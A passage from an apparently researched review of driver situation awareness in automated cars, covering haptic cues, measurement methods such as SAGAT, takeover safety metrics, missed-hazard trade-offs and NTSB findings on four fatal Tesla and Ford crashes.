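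The label "road closed" stays accurate for as long as anyone needs it, because the road stays closed. But a driver taking over also needs to know the positions and speeds of other cars, which change within seconds. A driver eight seconds from a broken-down van might feel a vibration that means "lane blocked". To choose between braking and changing lane, the driver would also have to know how far away the van is, where the car on the left is and how quickly it is approaching.

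The name of the event contains none of this. More vibrations could add some of it, but people can tell only a handful apart, and the car would have to keep updating them. The name does give the driver a reason to look up and an idea of what to look for, which could save a valuable second or two in working out the scene. Pandey's experiment can't show whether it does, because participants answered the questions before the scene appeared.

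How much this matters depends on the car's level of automation. In terms of the driver's three loops, recognising a cue helps with strategic decisions and the early part of tactical ones, such as whether to leave at the next exit. At Level 4, the setting Pandey chose, a passenger may just want to know why the car is about to slow down. Recognising the cue is only a start for a Level 2 driver, who has to judge the gap to the left.

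### What SAGAT can and cannot detect

If these doubts are right, much of the problem lies in using SAGAT with people who aren't watching the road. As a general method, SAGAT has more evidence behind it than any alternative. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which draws together 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, suggests it as the best current practice.

Most of that evidence concerns sensitivity, which is how often SAGAT scores differed between two conditions when theory predicted they would. They differed in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the method as intended, by pausing the task, testing enough people and analysing each level or question separately. Asking questions only at the end departs from the method and can reduce sensitivity, and half of Pandey's participants answered theirs at the end.

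These percentages are impressive but not entirely independent, since Endsley devised SAGAT and also wrote the analyses behind much of the evidence. They also don't show what the scores measure. A SAGAT score depends on whether the answers are right, regardless of how the person reached them. That rarely matters for a pilot watching instruments, because the instruments are the only source of the answers. But if researchers teach one group a code that contains some of the answers, the groups' SAGAT scores will differ whether or not the code has made anyone more aware of the traffic.

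A stricter check is whether people who score well also perform well. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies using various measures, found a moderate association between situation awareness and performance. The most relevant single study is a 1997 driving experiment by Gugerty, reviewed in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018). Gugerty stopped a simple driving simulation and asked people to mark the other cars on a plan of the road. Among 190 people, those who placed the cars more accurately also tended to avoid more crashes, with a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. The result is a good reason to want drivers to know where the other cars are. But the name of a hazard doesn't include those positions, so it gives little reason to expect safer driving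 from someone who knows only that there is an accident ahead.

Memory creates another bias. In a later experiment, Gugerty found that people forgot some of the cars' locations during the 14 seconds they took to report them. Pandey allowed 20 seconds for each of four questions, so participants answered the last one at least a minute after the screen went blank. People can easily remember a name for that long, but they may forget where a moving car was. This put anyone who had looked up and seen the traffic at a disadvantage compared with someone who had only a word to remember.

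De Winter and colleagues raise a related objection, that people don't bother to memorise what they can look up. They cite a planning experiment in which teams communicated by voice alone, with video or over a data link. Teams with richer media had worse SAGAT scores, apparently because they left the information on the screen instead of memorising it. Judged by those scores alone, the teams would have been better off with less information. Drivers who glance at the road every seven seconds may also rely on looking again instead of memorising what they see.

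Researchers still disagree about whether SAGAT is partly a memory test. De Winter and colleagues describe a study of 89 people in which SAGAT scores did not improve predictions of air traffic control performance beyond what ordinary cognitive tests provided. However, *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports a meta-analysis that found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory.

### Measuring awareness by where people look

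De Winter and colleagues prefer to measure awareness by checking whether people look at the right thing at the right time. They asked 86 students to watch six dials with moving pointers and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank, and the students drew where the pointers had been. They put the pointer on the correct side of the line only 57.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These scores had a correlation of 0.20 with how many crossings the students caught, compared with 0.78 for the share of crossings at which they had been looking at the right dial.

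The comparison somewhat favours eye tracking. Students could hardly catch a crossing reliably without looking at the dial, so the gaze and performance scores were bound to agree to some extent. The pointers also moved at random, so students had nothing to understand and little worth remembering, whereas traffic is easier to remember because it makes sense. Even in this task, looking was far from sufficient, since students missed 39% of the crossings that happened while they were looking at the right dial.

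The two approaches give opposite results for Pandey's experiment. Participants with cues were more aware than the others when judged by their answers, but much less aware when judged by their looks at the road. Neither approach is neutral. A gaze measure relies on the assumption that information arrives through the eyes, which supporters of informing cues reject. A driver who felt through the seat that a car was approaching would be scored as unaware of it. SAGAT would count that driver as aware, but it would also count a driver who made a lucky inference from a name.

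Some researchers hope to combine eye tracking with questions about what drivers noticed. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) describes pausing driving videos, removing the cars and pedestrians from the picture, and asking viewers what had been there. The aim was to estimate their answers from where they had looked, so that a car could eventually judge a driver's awareness without asking. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (2021) reports a model that did something similar for takeovers with reasonably high accuracy. Such models could be very useful when a driver looks up after a takeover request. If the driver keeps playing and relies on cues from the seat, the models would need information about what the seat had conveyed and whether the driver had understood it.

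### Asking without stopping the drive

SAGAT also interrupts the out-of-the-loop state that researchers want to study. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* notes that it is often not the first choice in takeover studies, and mentions a team that rejected it because the pauses might bring drivers back into the loop. Pandey's participants had up to five pauses in 16 minutes of driving, unlike the long, dull trips on which drivers lose track of the road.

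The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the pause. The researcher asks a question while the task continues and everything is still in view, then records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. In principle this suits a driver with a phone, because it doesn't penalise people for not having memorised the scene, and the response time indicates how quickly they can find out what matters. If cues help drivers make sense of the road when they look up, response times should be shorter.

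In practice, SPAM has a weaker record. *Measuring Situation Awareness* gives its sensitivity as 64%. SPAM harmed performance or added to workload in six of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such harm found any. People can also put off answering until they are less busy, and a question about the left-hand lane prompts the driver to look there.

Self-ratings are less reliable, though easier to collect. SART, the usual questionnaire, generally correlates little or not at all with SAGAT, and people who have just done well at a task may rate their awareness highly regardless of what they knew. In the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA), people answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes one study in which people with higher SART ratings were more confident but less accurate.

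The same doubt applies to the high SART ratings for the vibrating vest in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Compared with screens alone, the vest alone did not significantly raise participants' ratings of their own understanding, but the vest and screens together did. Participants also said aloud how many vehicles were converging on theirs, from where and in what order. The researchers could have checked those reports against the simulation, but they published only the ratings, so it isn't known whether people who felt more aware were right more often.

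A better test of informing cues would combine several of these methods. It would stop the drive at the same moment for everyone, after participants with cues had time to look up, and ask where the other cars were, which was gaining and how sure the participant was. It could also include people who heard the name of each event but never saw the drive. If they answered as many questions correctly as the participants who felt vibrations, the questions would be too easy to answer from the name alone.

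## Whether a better-informed driver takes over more safely

A driver who could answer every question about the traffic might still brake too late or swerve into the car on the left. The case for informing cues depends on the assumption that drivers who know more usually take over better. To test this, researchers have to measure how well a takeover goes, and the usual measure, takeover time, is a poor guide.

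### Why a fast takeover may not be a safe one

Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate action, whether or not that action was right. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with very little notice tend to act quickly and badly, partly because they overreact. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), a study of how long drivers take to settle down after a takeover, cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. It also cites an experiment in which situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice. A carmaker that aimed for the shortest takeover time would therefore give drivers much less notice than they need to understand the road.

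Takeover time can also stay the same when the danger changes. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) varied how far 30 drivers could see in a simulator, how closely they followed the car in front and how that car's speed changed. Drivers took 3.12 seconds to react on average, and none of the three factors significantly changed this time. The researchers judged risk by the minimum time to collision instead.

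*PADA-AD Test* (2022), a standard procedure for comparing takeover designs, separates how quickly drivers perceive a request from how well it helps them choose a response and how well they carry that response out. Takeover time mostly reflects the first of these. Other measures reveal more about the rest:

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting something, in seconds | It assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed, although the driver may be braking |
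| Peak braking | How hard the driver braked, which is usually harder after a late start | Some hazards call for hard braking however alert the driver is |
| Lane keeping | How far the car strays from the middle of its lane, or how soon it will cross the line | A deliberate swerve can look like poor control |
| Mirror checks | Whether the driver looked for other traffic before moving | A driver can look without understanding |
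| Collisions | Whether the takeover failed outright | Near misses count as successes |

Minimum time to collision needs some care, because time to collision can fall while the driver is doing everything right. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, show that it starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than:

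closing speed² ÷ gap

Suppose the driver with the phone is travelling at 30 metres a second and starts to brake 180 metres from the van, when the time to collision is six seconds. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared is enough to stop before the van, but time to collision will rise at once only if the driver brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at 4 metres per second squared will stop with about 67 metres to spare, although time to collision first dips to 5.8 seconds.

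A driver who starts braking only 75 metres away, at 8 metres per second squared, also stops with 19 metres to spare, but time to collision drops to about 2.2 seconds. The minimum time to collision therefore distinguishes the comfortable stop from the narrow one, but a falling value does not by itself show that a takeover is going badly.

### How well awareness predicts performance

*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash et al., 2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers that compared people's situation awareness with how well they did a task. The average correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

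A correlation of 0.26 is weak. If researchers split people into a more aware half and a less aware half, and scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the more aware half would perform better than the typical person. If awareness had nothing to do with performance, the figure would be 50%.

The results also varied widely, with a plausible range for individual correlations from −0.15 to 0.60. At a correlation of 0.60, about 70% of the more aware half would do better than the typical person, compared with about 45% at −0.15. The correlation in Gugerty's driving experiment was 0.44, in the upper part of the range. Knowing where the other cars are may therefore matter more in driving than awareness does in the average task, though this is only one study.

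Bakdash and co-authors conclude that measures which improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. This doesn't prove that awareness hardly matters, because their analysis covers many kinds of task, and errors in measuring awareness make any real relationship look weaker. The papers they analyzed also used ten different measures of awareness, some of which may capture confidence more than knowledge. But the average correlation between awareness and performance was medium at best for all ten, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole result.

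This is closer than it sounds to the moderate association reported in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, because researchers often call a correlation of 0.3 medium.

Some earlier reviews reported a stronger link because of how they chose their results. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticise Endsley's 2019 review for using statistical significance to select and score results. In an experiment with 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant. If a reviewer averages only the significant positive results from such experiments, the average will be above 0.36 even when the true correlation is 0.26.

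The wide range makes sense if only some knowledge affects what people do. Drivers in the Angry Birds experiment, for example, needed to know whether the left lane was free, not that there was a slow vehicle ahead. A cue may therefore greatly raise a driver's awareness score without providing the one fact that the decision depends on.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Drivers can also know what is ahead and do nothing, because they expect the car to deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees, on a test track. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car almost flawlessly at up to 70 km/h, with instructions to supervise it. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane. The driver had about three seconds to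 respond.

The Volvo braked by itself for the first 30 participants. They received only brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The car did not brake for the other 76 participants, who had fuller instructions and received reminders if they looked away too much. Sixty of them also had half an hour of training, with videos, which explained that the car might not detect an obstacle and that they would have to brake or steer. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road 93% of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first group. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle.

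Reminders to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help the trained drivers either. Nine of the 30 who got reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't get them.

Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. One driver said they had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Eleven of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they had to act.

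Victor and colleagues describe all 21 as crashing with their eyes on the obstacle. But by their own figures, about six of those 16 trained drivers had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, so inattention probably contributed to some of the crashes. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, when they may have been looking for an explanation. They knew they were on a test track, with experimenters in the car, and some thought a collision would probably be harmless, so the figure on a public road could be well below 28%.

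The experiment still shows that some people can watch an obstacle approach and leave it to the car. Supporters of situation awareness can fairly reply that these drivers were not fully aware, since Merat and colleagues' definition of monitoring includes understanding what the automation will do next. But the knowledge they lacked was about the car, and a cue meaning "obstacle ahead" would only have repeated what they could already see through the windscreen.

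Such a cue might even make things worse. A driver who feels the seat signal an obstacle has good reason to think the car has detected it, and may conclude that the car is about to brake. Sonoda and Wada's wristbands increased drivers' trust by showing them that the car had detected other vehicles. At Level 2, an informing cue that doesn't make clear who is going to act could therefore lead drivers to wrongly expect the car to act, as Victor and colleagues' drivers did. A takeover request avoids this problem because it makes clear that the driver must act.

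The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) also found the delay between seeing and acting. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the automation on than when driving by hand, and had less time to collision. But they showed little sign of being slower to look at the hazards. The only significant difference in when they first looked involved a pedestrian who never stepped out, and the researchers suspect it was due to chance.

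### Takeovers on real roads

Takeover experiments usually begin with a request from the car, but drivers of Level 2 cars often take over because they dislike what the car is doing. To study these takeovers, Wang and Zhou assembled a dataset called ADAS-TO from their own recordings around Tampa, Florida, and recordings that drivers contributed. It contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, each with video and a record of the car's movements. After removing turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, they had 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

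In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

Brakes take time to slow a car, and time to collision can keep falling even during a sensible stop, so the drivers did not necessarily make the situation more dangerous. People also tend to take over when the gap is already shrinking, so the next few seconds might have been worse with the automation on, though the recordings can't show whether they would have been. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of these conflicts were over within five seconds, meaning that the car had stopped closing the gap or time to collision had returned to its earlier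 level.

The data do show that a takeover isn't finished when the driver touches the brake. Most of these drivers apparently stepped in without a request. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, they began to act before the automation disengaged, though usually by less than a tenth of a second. They had presumably noticed a problem, and the safety margin still shrank afterwards. A driver who has to look up from a phone first would respond later. At 30 metres a second, the car covers another 36 metres in 1.2 seconds.

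Wang and Zhou also studied what prompts drivers to take over. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, then used it to predict how a person would have approached the vehicle ahead. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. For example, if the model predicted a time to collision of 10 seconds and the actual time was 9.1 seconds, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher.

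This fits the idea that drivers notice when the car fails to brake as they would. But the model improved very little on predictions based on speed and distance alone. The dataset also has no record of where drivers were looking or what they knew, so it can't show whether better-informed drivers took over more safely.

The recordings also show a practical limit on informing cues. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of these, the video showed the vehicle, but the car's recorded data omitted it, included it late or didn't match the video. The recordings don't show why. A vibrating seat that relied on the same data could have given the driver a late or misleading cue, or none.

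### The hazard, the driver's other task and the signal

If awareness matters mainly when it affects a decision, the kind of hazard should make a large difference. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 38 drivers in a simulator. The drivers held a conversation, did a spoken memory task or had no additional task. They then heard a spoken request to take control, either because a pedestrian had walked into the road or because a crashed car was blocking the left lane.

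Drivers took about 15 seconds from their first action to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to get past the crashed car. They also braked harder for the pedestrian. The conversation and the memory task changed these times by less than a second, and neither effect was statistically significant. Azimi and colleagues conclude that the type of hazard affected the takeover much more than mental load did. They suggest that the car should give earlier or more urgent takeover requests for pedestrians, whose movements are harder to predict.

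The result for hazards is convincing, although a longer takeover isn't necessarily worse, since a careful driver may well wait for a pedestrian to move. The result for mental load is weaker. Timing started at the driver's first action, so it left out the delay before that, when a distracted driver might lose the most time. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, and both tasks left drivers' eyes free.

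Drivers also rated the memory task as less mentally demanding than having nothing else to do. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching an automated car is itself demanding, which is consistent with what Heikoop's drivers reported. Their other explanation is that drivers neglected the memory task because they expected a takeover request, in which case the experiment hardly tested mental load.

Tasks that occupy the eyes seem to slow drivers down. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, had 18 drivers listen to music, watch videos, or read news and summarise it aloud. Drivers generally reacted more slowly after the videos or the news than after music, and more slowly in town than on a motorway. Only 12 or 13 drivers had usable data for these comparisons. The researchers timed reactions but didn't measure how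 well people drove afterwards, a gap they acknowledge.

Liu, Shangguan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Cognitive Workload and Driver Performance*, tested whether touch could make takeovers easier. They fitted a steering wheel with vibration motors and small air sacs that pressed against the hands. In a simulator, 27 people had to change lane to avoid a stopped vehicle. They reacted faster to a beep combined with vibration or air pressure than to a beep alone. Their average workload score was 58 with the beep alone, 46 with touch alone and 32 with both.

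These benefits may come from having two signals rather than from touch itself. The experiment is also weaker evidence about safety than it appears. A longer "time to collision" is reported as an improvement, but the measure is defined as the time from the request until the driver has avoided the collision, so a driver who manoeuvres more slowly gets a better score.

Some participants also responded incorrectly to the signal's direction. When vibration on the left told them to move left, only 78% did so correctly, compared with 89% for air pressure. Everyone responded correctly to signals to move right. Some participants felt a vibration on one side as if the whole wheel were shaking. A signal can therefore make a takeover feel easier and start sooner even when more than one in five drivers don't follow it correctly.

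### Which parts of a takeover cues have improved

Cues have helped most at the start of a takeover, and the evidence becomes thinner as the outcome gets closer to what matters for safety:

| Part of the takeover | What experiments have found |
|---|---|
| Noticing the request | Drivers respond sooner to sound or vibration than to most purely visual requests, and sooner still to two signals at once |
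| Checking the traffic | General Motors' vibrating seat led to more systematic mirror checks, but colours that showed which lane was safe led to fewer |
| Choosing a response | Drivers chose better when they could see whether the next lane was free, but not when the car only highlighted the hazard |
| Controlling the car | Lane colours made manoeuvres gentler, while some instructional vibrations made acceleration harsher |
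| Avoiding a collision | Lights combined with vibration did not reduce crashes in van den Beukel and colleagues' experiment, which had too few crashes to settle the matter |

Most of these results come from requests that required the driver to act. The clearest benefit of an informing cue is still that drivers with the General Motors seat changed lanes more efficiently when they had to do so immediately after a handover. Many other tests of informing cues, including those by Pandey and by Wang and colleagues, did not involve a takeover.

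Researchers have apparently not tested whether an informing cue changes both what drivers know just before a takeover and how close that same takeover comes to a collision. One experiment could measure both. *Highly automated driving* (2025), a study of how attention and mental control affect takeovers, counted a takeover as successful if the driver avoided hitting the obstacle and two fast cars nearby. Immediately afterwards, drivers marked on a plan which other vehicles they had seen when the request came. A study of informing cues could take the same measurements with and without a vibrating seat, and ask drivers whether they had expected the car to act.

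Testing this by counting only collisions would require many drivers. If 28% of drivers crash without a cue, as in Victor and colleagues' experiment, and a cue halves that figure, researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The General Motors experiment had 26 drivers in all. Measuring minimum time to collision would require fewer drivers, because it distinguishes a narrow escape from a comfortable stop even when nobody crashes.

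## What happens when the car gives no cue

A vibrating seat can warn the driver of a hazard only if the car's sensors have detected it, or if a map or another vehicle has reported it. Otherwise the car probably won't brake for the hazard either, so the driver gets no cue when only the driver can prevent a crash. How much harm this does depends on how often cars miss hazards and how much drivers have come to rely on cues.

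### Known limits, late detections and unannounced failures

Cues work best when the car can predict when its automation will reach a limit. At 108 km/h, a car two kilometres from the end of the stretch where its automation works has over a minute to prepare the driver. It could give an informing cue at once and a takeover request later, so the driver could finish a round of the game and then study the traffic.

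Maps make more of a system's limits predictable, but they go out of date. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, allows hands-free driving only on certain motorways with detailed maps. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a BlueCruise crash in roadworks in Philadelphia. Signs showed a temporary speed limit of 45 mph, but the car's map still listed 55 mph, even though it was the latest version available to Ford.

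Messages from other vehicles could warn of hazards too recent for any map. In San Antonio, according to the same report, a driver swerved around a stationary Honda 5 to 15 seconds before a Ford hit it. A message from the swerving car could have warned the Ford 170 to 500 metres ahead of the Honda. But such messages can help only when a vehicle near the hazard can send them, and the Honda dated from 1999, while the car that swerved didn't even have cruise control.

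Sometimes the car detects a hazard too late. In Philadelphia, the Ford's radar and camera registered a stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away. The system rated its confidence in this detection 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5.

Engineers could make cues arrive sooner by requiring less evidence for a cue than for braking, since a false buzz is less dangerous than sudden braking on a motorway. A pulse meaning "possible obstacle" might then give the driver an extra second or two. This would still have failed in Philadelphia, because the car's data showed no vehicle ahead between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before the crash.

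In an unannounced failure, the car misses or misjudges the hazard and gives no signal, so cues cannot help. The lack of a cue may also mislead the driver. Someone used to feeling the seat pulse for each obstacle has reason to take a still seat as a sign that the lane is clear.

Engineers may also know about a weakness that the car can't usefully signal. By design, the adaptive cruise control in these Fords did not slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), and the owner's manual didn't specifically say so. In one of these Fords, the driver with the phone, travelling at 108 km/h, would have to rely on separate collision warning and emergency braking systems to respond to the van. A seat could signal this limit only by vibrating for as long as the car stayed above 105 km/h, so drivers would have to learn about it before setting off.

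### Why cars ignore some of what they detect

Ford told the NTSB that it chose the 65 mph limit to avoid false alarms. Radar measures speed well, but a sign, an overpass or a bridge support can register as a stopped vehicle. Braking hard for a bridge could cause a rear-end crash.

A hypothetical example shows why this is so difficult. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and other fixed objects for every stopped vehicle it meets in its lane. If it mistakes only one in 1,000 of these objects for a hazard, it will give ten false alerts for every stopped vehicle. Requiring stronger evidence might cut that to one, but the car would then miss more stopped vehicles.

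Any system that signals rare hazards must trade off missed hazards against false alarms. More false alarms are acceptable from a cue that only informs the driver than from automatic emergency braking, but a driver who repeatedly looks up from a game and sees only a bridge may stop looking up.

### How drivers respond to alerts that miss or mislead

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, responding when an alert comes, from reliance, assuming there is no hazard when none comes. False alerts tend to weaken compliance. Missed hazards should weaken reliance, but a driver whose car rarely misses one has little chance to learn that it can. It therefore seems more reasonable to stop checking for hazards as the alerts improve.

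Several experiments described earlier found signs of reliance. Drivers looked at the road less with General Motors' vibrating seat, and participants in *Buzz Buzz* looked up about a quarter as often with cues as without. Meng and colleagues' participants showed compliance by braking for about 30% of false alerts.

Misleading help can do more harm than a false alarm. In Mulder and Abbink's experiment, incorrect steering support led to roughly three times as many collisions as manual driving. But that support pushed against the driver's hands, which a vibrating seat doesn't do, so the result is a poor guide to the harm from an incorrect cue that only informs the driver.

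There is less evidence on what drivers do when automation fails without a signal. *Buzz Buzz* describes a preliminary study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which ten people drove along a winding road with a joystick while doing a visual search task on another screen. When the full automation failed, they recovered and kept the vehicle on the road. This is encouraging, but drivers can soon notice that a vehicle has stopped following a bend, whereas a car that fails to detect a van keeps driving smoothly until it hits the van.

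Drivers who get no cue have to spot the hazard themselves, and a quick look may not be enough. The NTSB describes two laboratory experiments with short clips of road scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, younger people needed about 250 milliseconds to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older people needed about 450. When only 1% contained a hazard, people given only a brief view missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A driver who expects a seat cue for every obstacle has even less reason to expect an obstacle when the seat is still, so they may notice less in an occasional glance than they would in a car without cues.

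How long the driver has been looking away also matters. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision, just after drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond, and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds and didn't crash. The drivers in this experiment were driving by hand, so drivers of automated cars may well be slower.

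### How many cues can go missing

The figures from Pandey's experiment allow a rough estimate of when missing cues cancel out the benefit of the others. Participants with cues identified 87% of events, and those without cues identified 65%. Suppose that a driver who is used to cues notices only 20% of the events for which none comes. If m is the share of events with no cue, that driver identifies on average:

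87% × (1 − m) + 20% × m

Average awareness equals 65% when m, the share of cues that are missing, is 22/67, or about 0.33. Below that share, cues raise average awareness. But whenever a cue is missing, a driver who relies on cues has a 20% chance of noticing the event, compared with 65% for a driver who never had them.

The 20% is an assumption, not a measurement, because participants who had cues got one for every event in the experiment. The number of looks fell to just over a quarter, which gives a rough idea of the real figure. If the chance of noticing an event falls in proportion to the number of looks, it drops from 65% to about 17%. If each look gives the driver the same independent chance of noticing the event, it drops to about 25%. The break-even point is then between 31% and 35%, so it doesn't depend much on which estimate is closer to the truth. A researcher could measure the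 real figure by leaving out some of the cues without telling participants.

The break-even point of a third assumes that all events are equally important. But the driver's awareness adds relatively little when the car has detected a hazard, because the car can often slow down by itself, whereas the driver is the only safeguard when the car has missed one. If noticing a missed hazard matters ten times as much as noticing a detected one, the break-even point falls to 22/472, or just under 5%.

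Real cars may miss more than that in dangerous situations. Wang and Zhou reviewed dangerous takeovers and found that when a car was closing rapidly on another vehicle, its data on that vehicle were missing, late or inconsistent with the video in 30% of cases. The sample includes only cases where drivers had stepped in, so it probably overstates how often cars miss vehicles in general. But it suggests that cues would be missing more often when drivers need them.

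### Four fatal crashes

American investigators have examined several fatal crashes in which neither the Level 2 system nor the driver responded to a hazard. None of the cars used the seat to convey information about traffic, but they did alert their drivers in other ways. The table separates alerts about the driver's attention from alerts about the hazard.

| Crash | Alerts about the driver's attention | Alerts about the hazard | What the driver was doing |
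|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 (Tesla) | Seven messages during the trip, six followed by a chime | None | Seldom holding the wheel |
| Mountain View, California, 2018 (Tesla) | Two messages and one sound, all more than 15 minutes before the crash | None | Probably playing a phone game |
| San Antonio, Texas, 2024 (Ford) | A message and chime 29 seconds before the crash, and again 8 seconds before | Unknown, because the car didn't record it | Looking mostly at the navigation screen |
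| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, 2024 (Ford) | A message and chime 26 seconds before the crash | A warning requested in the last 0.2 seconds, which may not have reached the driver | Probably using a phone, and impaired by alcohol |

In Williston, the driver had hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes when the system required it, according to Fortune (2017). The car's repeated reminders were unrelated to the truck that crossed its path. According to New Equipment Digest, the NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify the truck and could not do so. It therefore gave no warning and did not brake.

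### Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was following another car on a motorway with Autopilot on. Seven seconds before the crash, the Tesla began to steer left, into the paved area between the main lanes and an exit. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that it sped up from 62 to nearly 71 mph (114 km/h) in the last three seconds. It then hit the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died.

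The car covered roughly 200 metres in those seven seconds, so a driver who was watching should have had time to steer back or at least brake hard. The driver didn't brake or steer. The car gave no collision warning and its automatic emergency braking did not activate, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*.

The earlier alerts were only reminders to hold the wheel. The last one came more than 15 minutes before the crash, according to CBS News. KQED reports that the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the final minute, but not in the last six seconds. By this measure, the driver was at least partly engaged until just before the crash.

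Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, was struck that "the car was silent" as it drove into the barrier. He argues in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel* that the radar must have detected the highly reflective crash cushion ahead. If so, the system had some evidence of an obstacle but didn't classify it as a hazard, and a seat that relied on the same classification would have given no cue either.

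NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to Autopilot's limitations, which led the car to steer out of its lane, and to the driver's failure to respond. It says the driver was probably distracted by a phone game and relied too much on the automation, and that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed.

The Drive reports that the driver had told relatives that the car couldn't get through this interchange safely on Autopilot. The car therefore gave no warning of a limit the driver already knew about. If Tesla had collected such experiences and added them to a map, the car could have alerted the driver on the approach or switched Autopilot off beforehand. Such alerts may be among the most useful cues for drivers who travel the same roads every day, but they would work only at places where the system had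 already failed and somebody had reported it.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

Both Fords were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode, with cameras that tracked the driver's gaze. Each hit a stationary vehicle at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered beforehand. Three people in or near the stationary vehicles died.

On 24 February 2024, the Ford was travelling at 120 km/h on a straight, lit road in San Antonio. The driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each glance looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

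The camera rated this driver as attentive, although the NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. The system gave an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The driver had bought the car new and driven it for more than 11,000 miles, and seemed to understand how BlueCruise worked.

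The Philadelphia crash happened on 3 March 2024. One car had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. The Ford was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its camera recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but a photograph from the same camera showed what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in another Mach-E and found that the system counted looking at the phone as looking at the road.

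The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit or more. The Ford's speed also reduced the time available. It reached the stopped cars about five seconds after they could have come into view, and at 45 mph it would have taken nearly eight. Another car had swerved out of the same lane shortly before, so the driver may have had even less time to see them.

The investigators concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation and had adequate opportunity to respond. They also found that the cars' collision warning and emergency braking systems probably couldn't handle the circumstances. Ford told them that it wouldn't expect current systems of this kind to reach the level of confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

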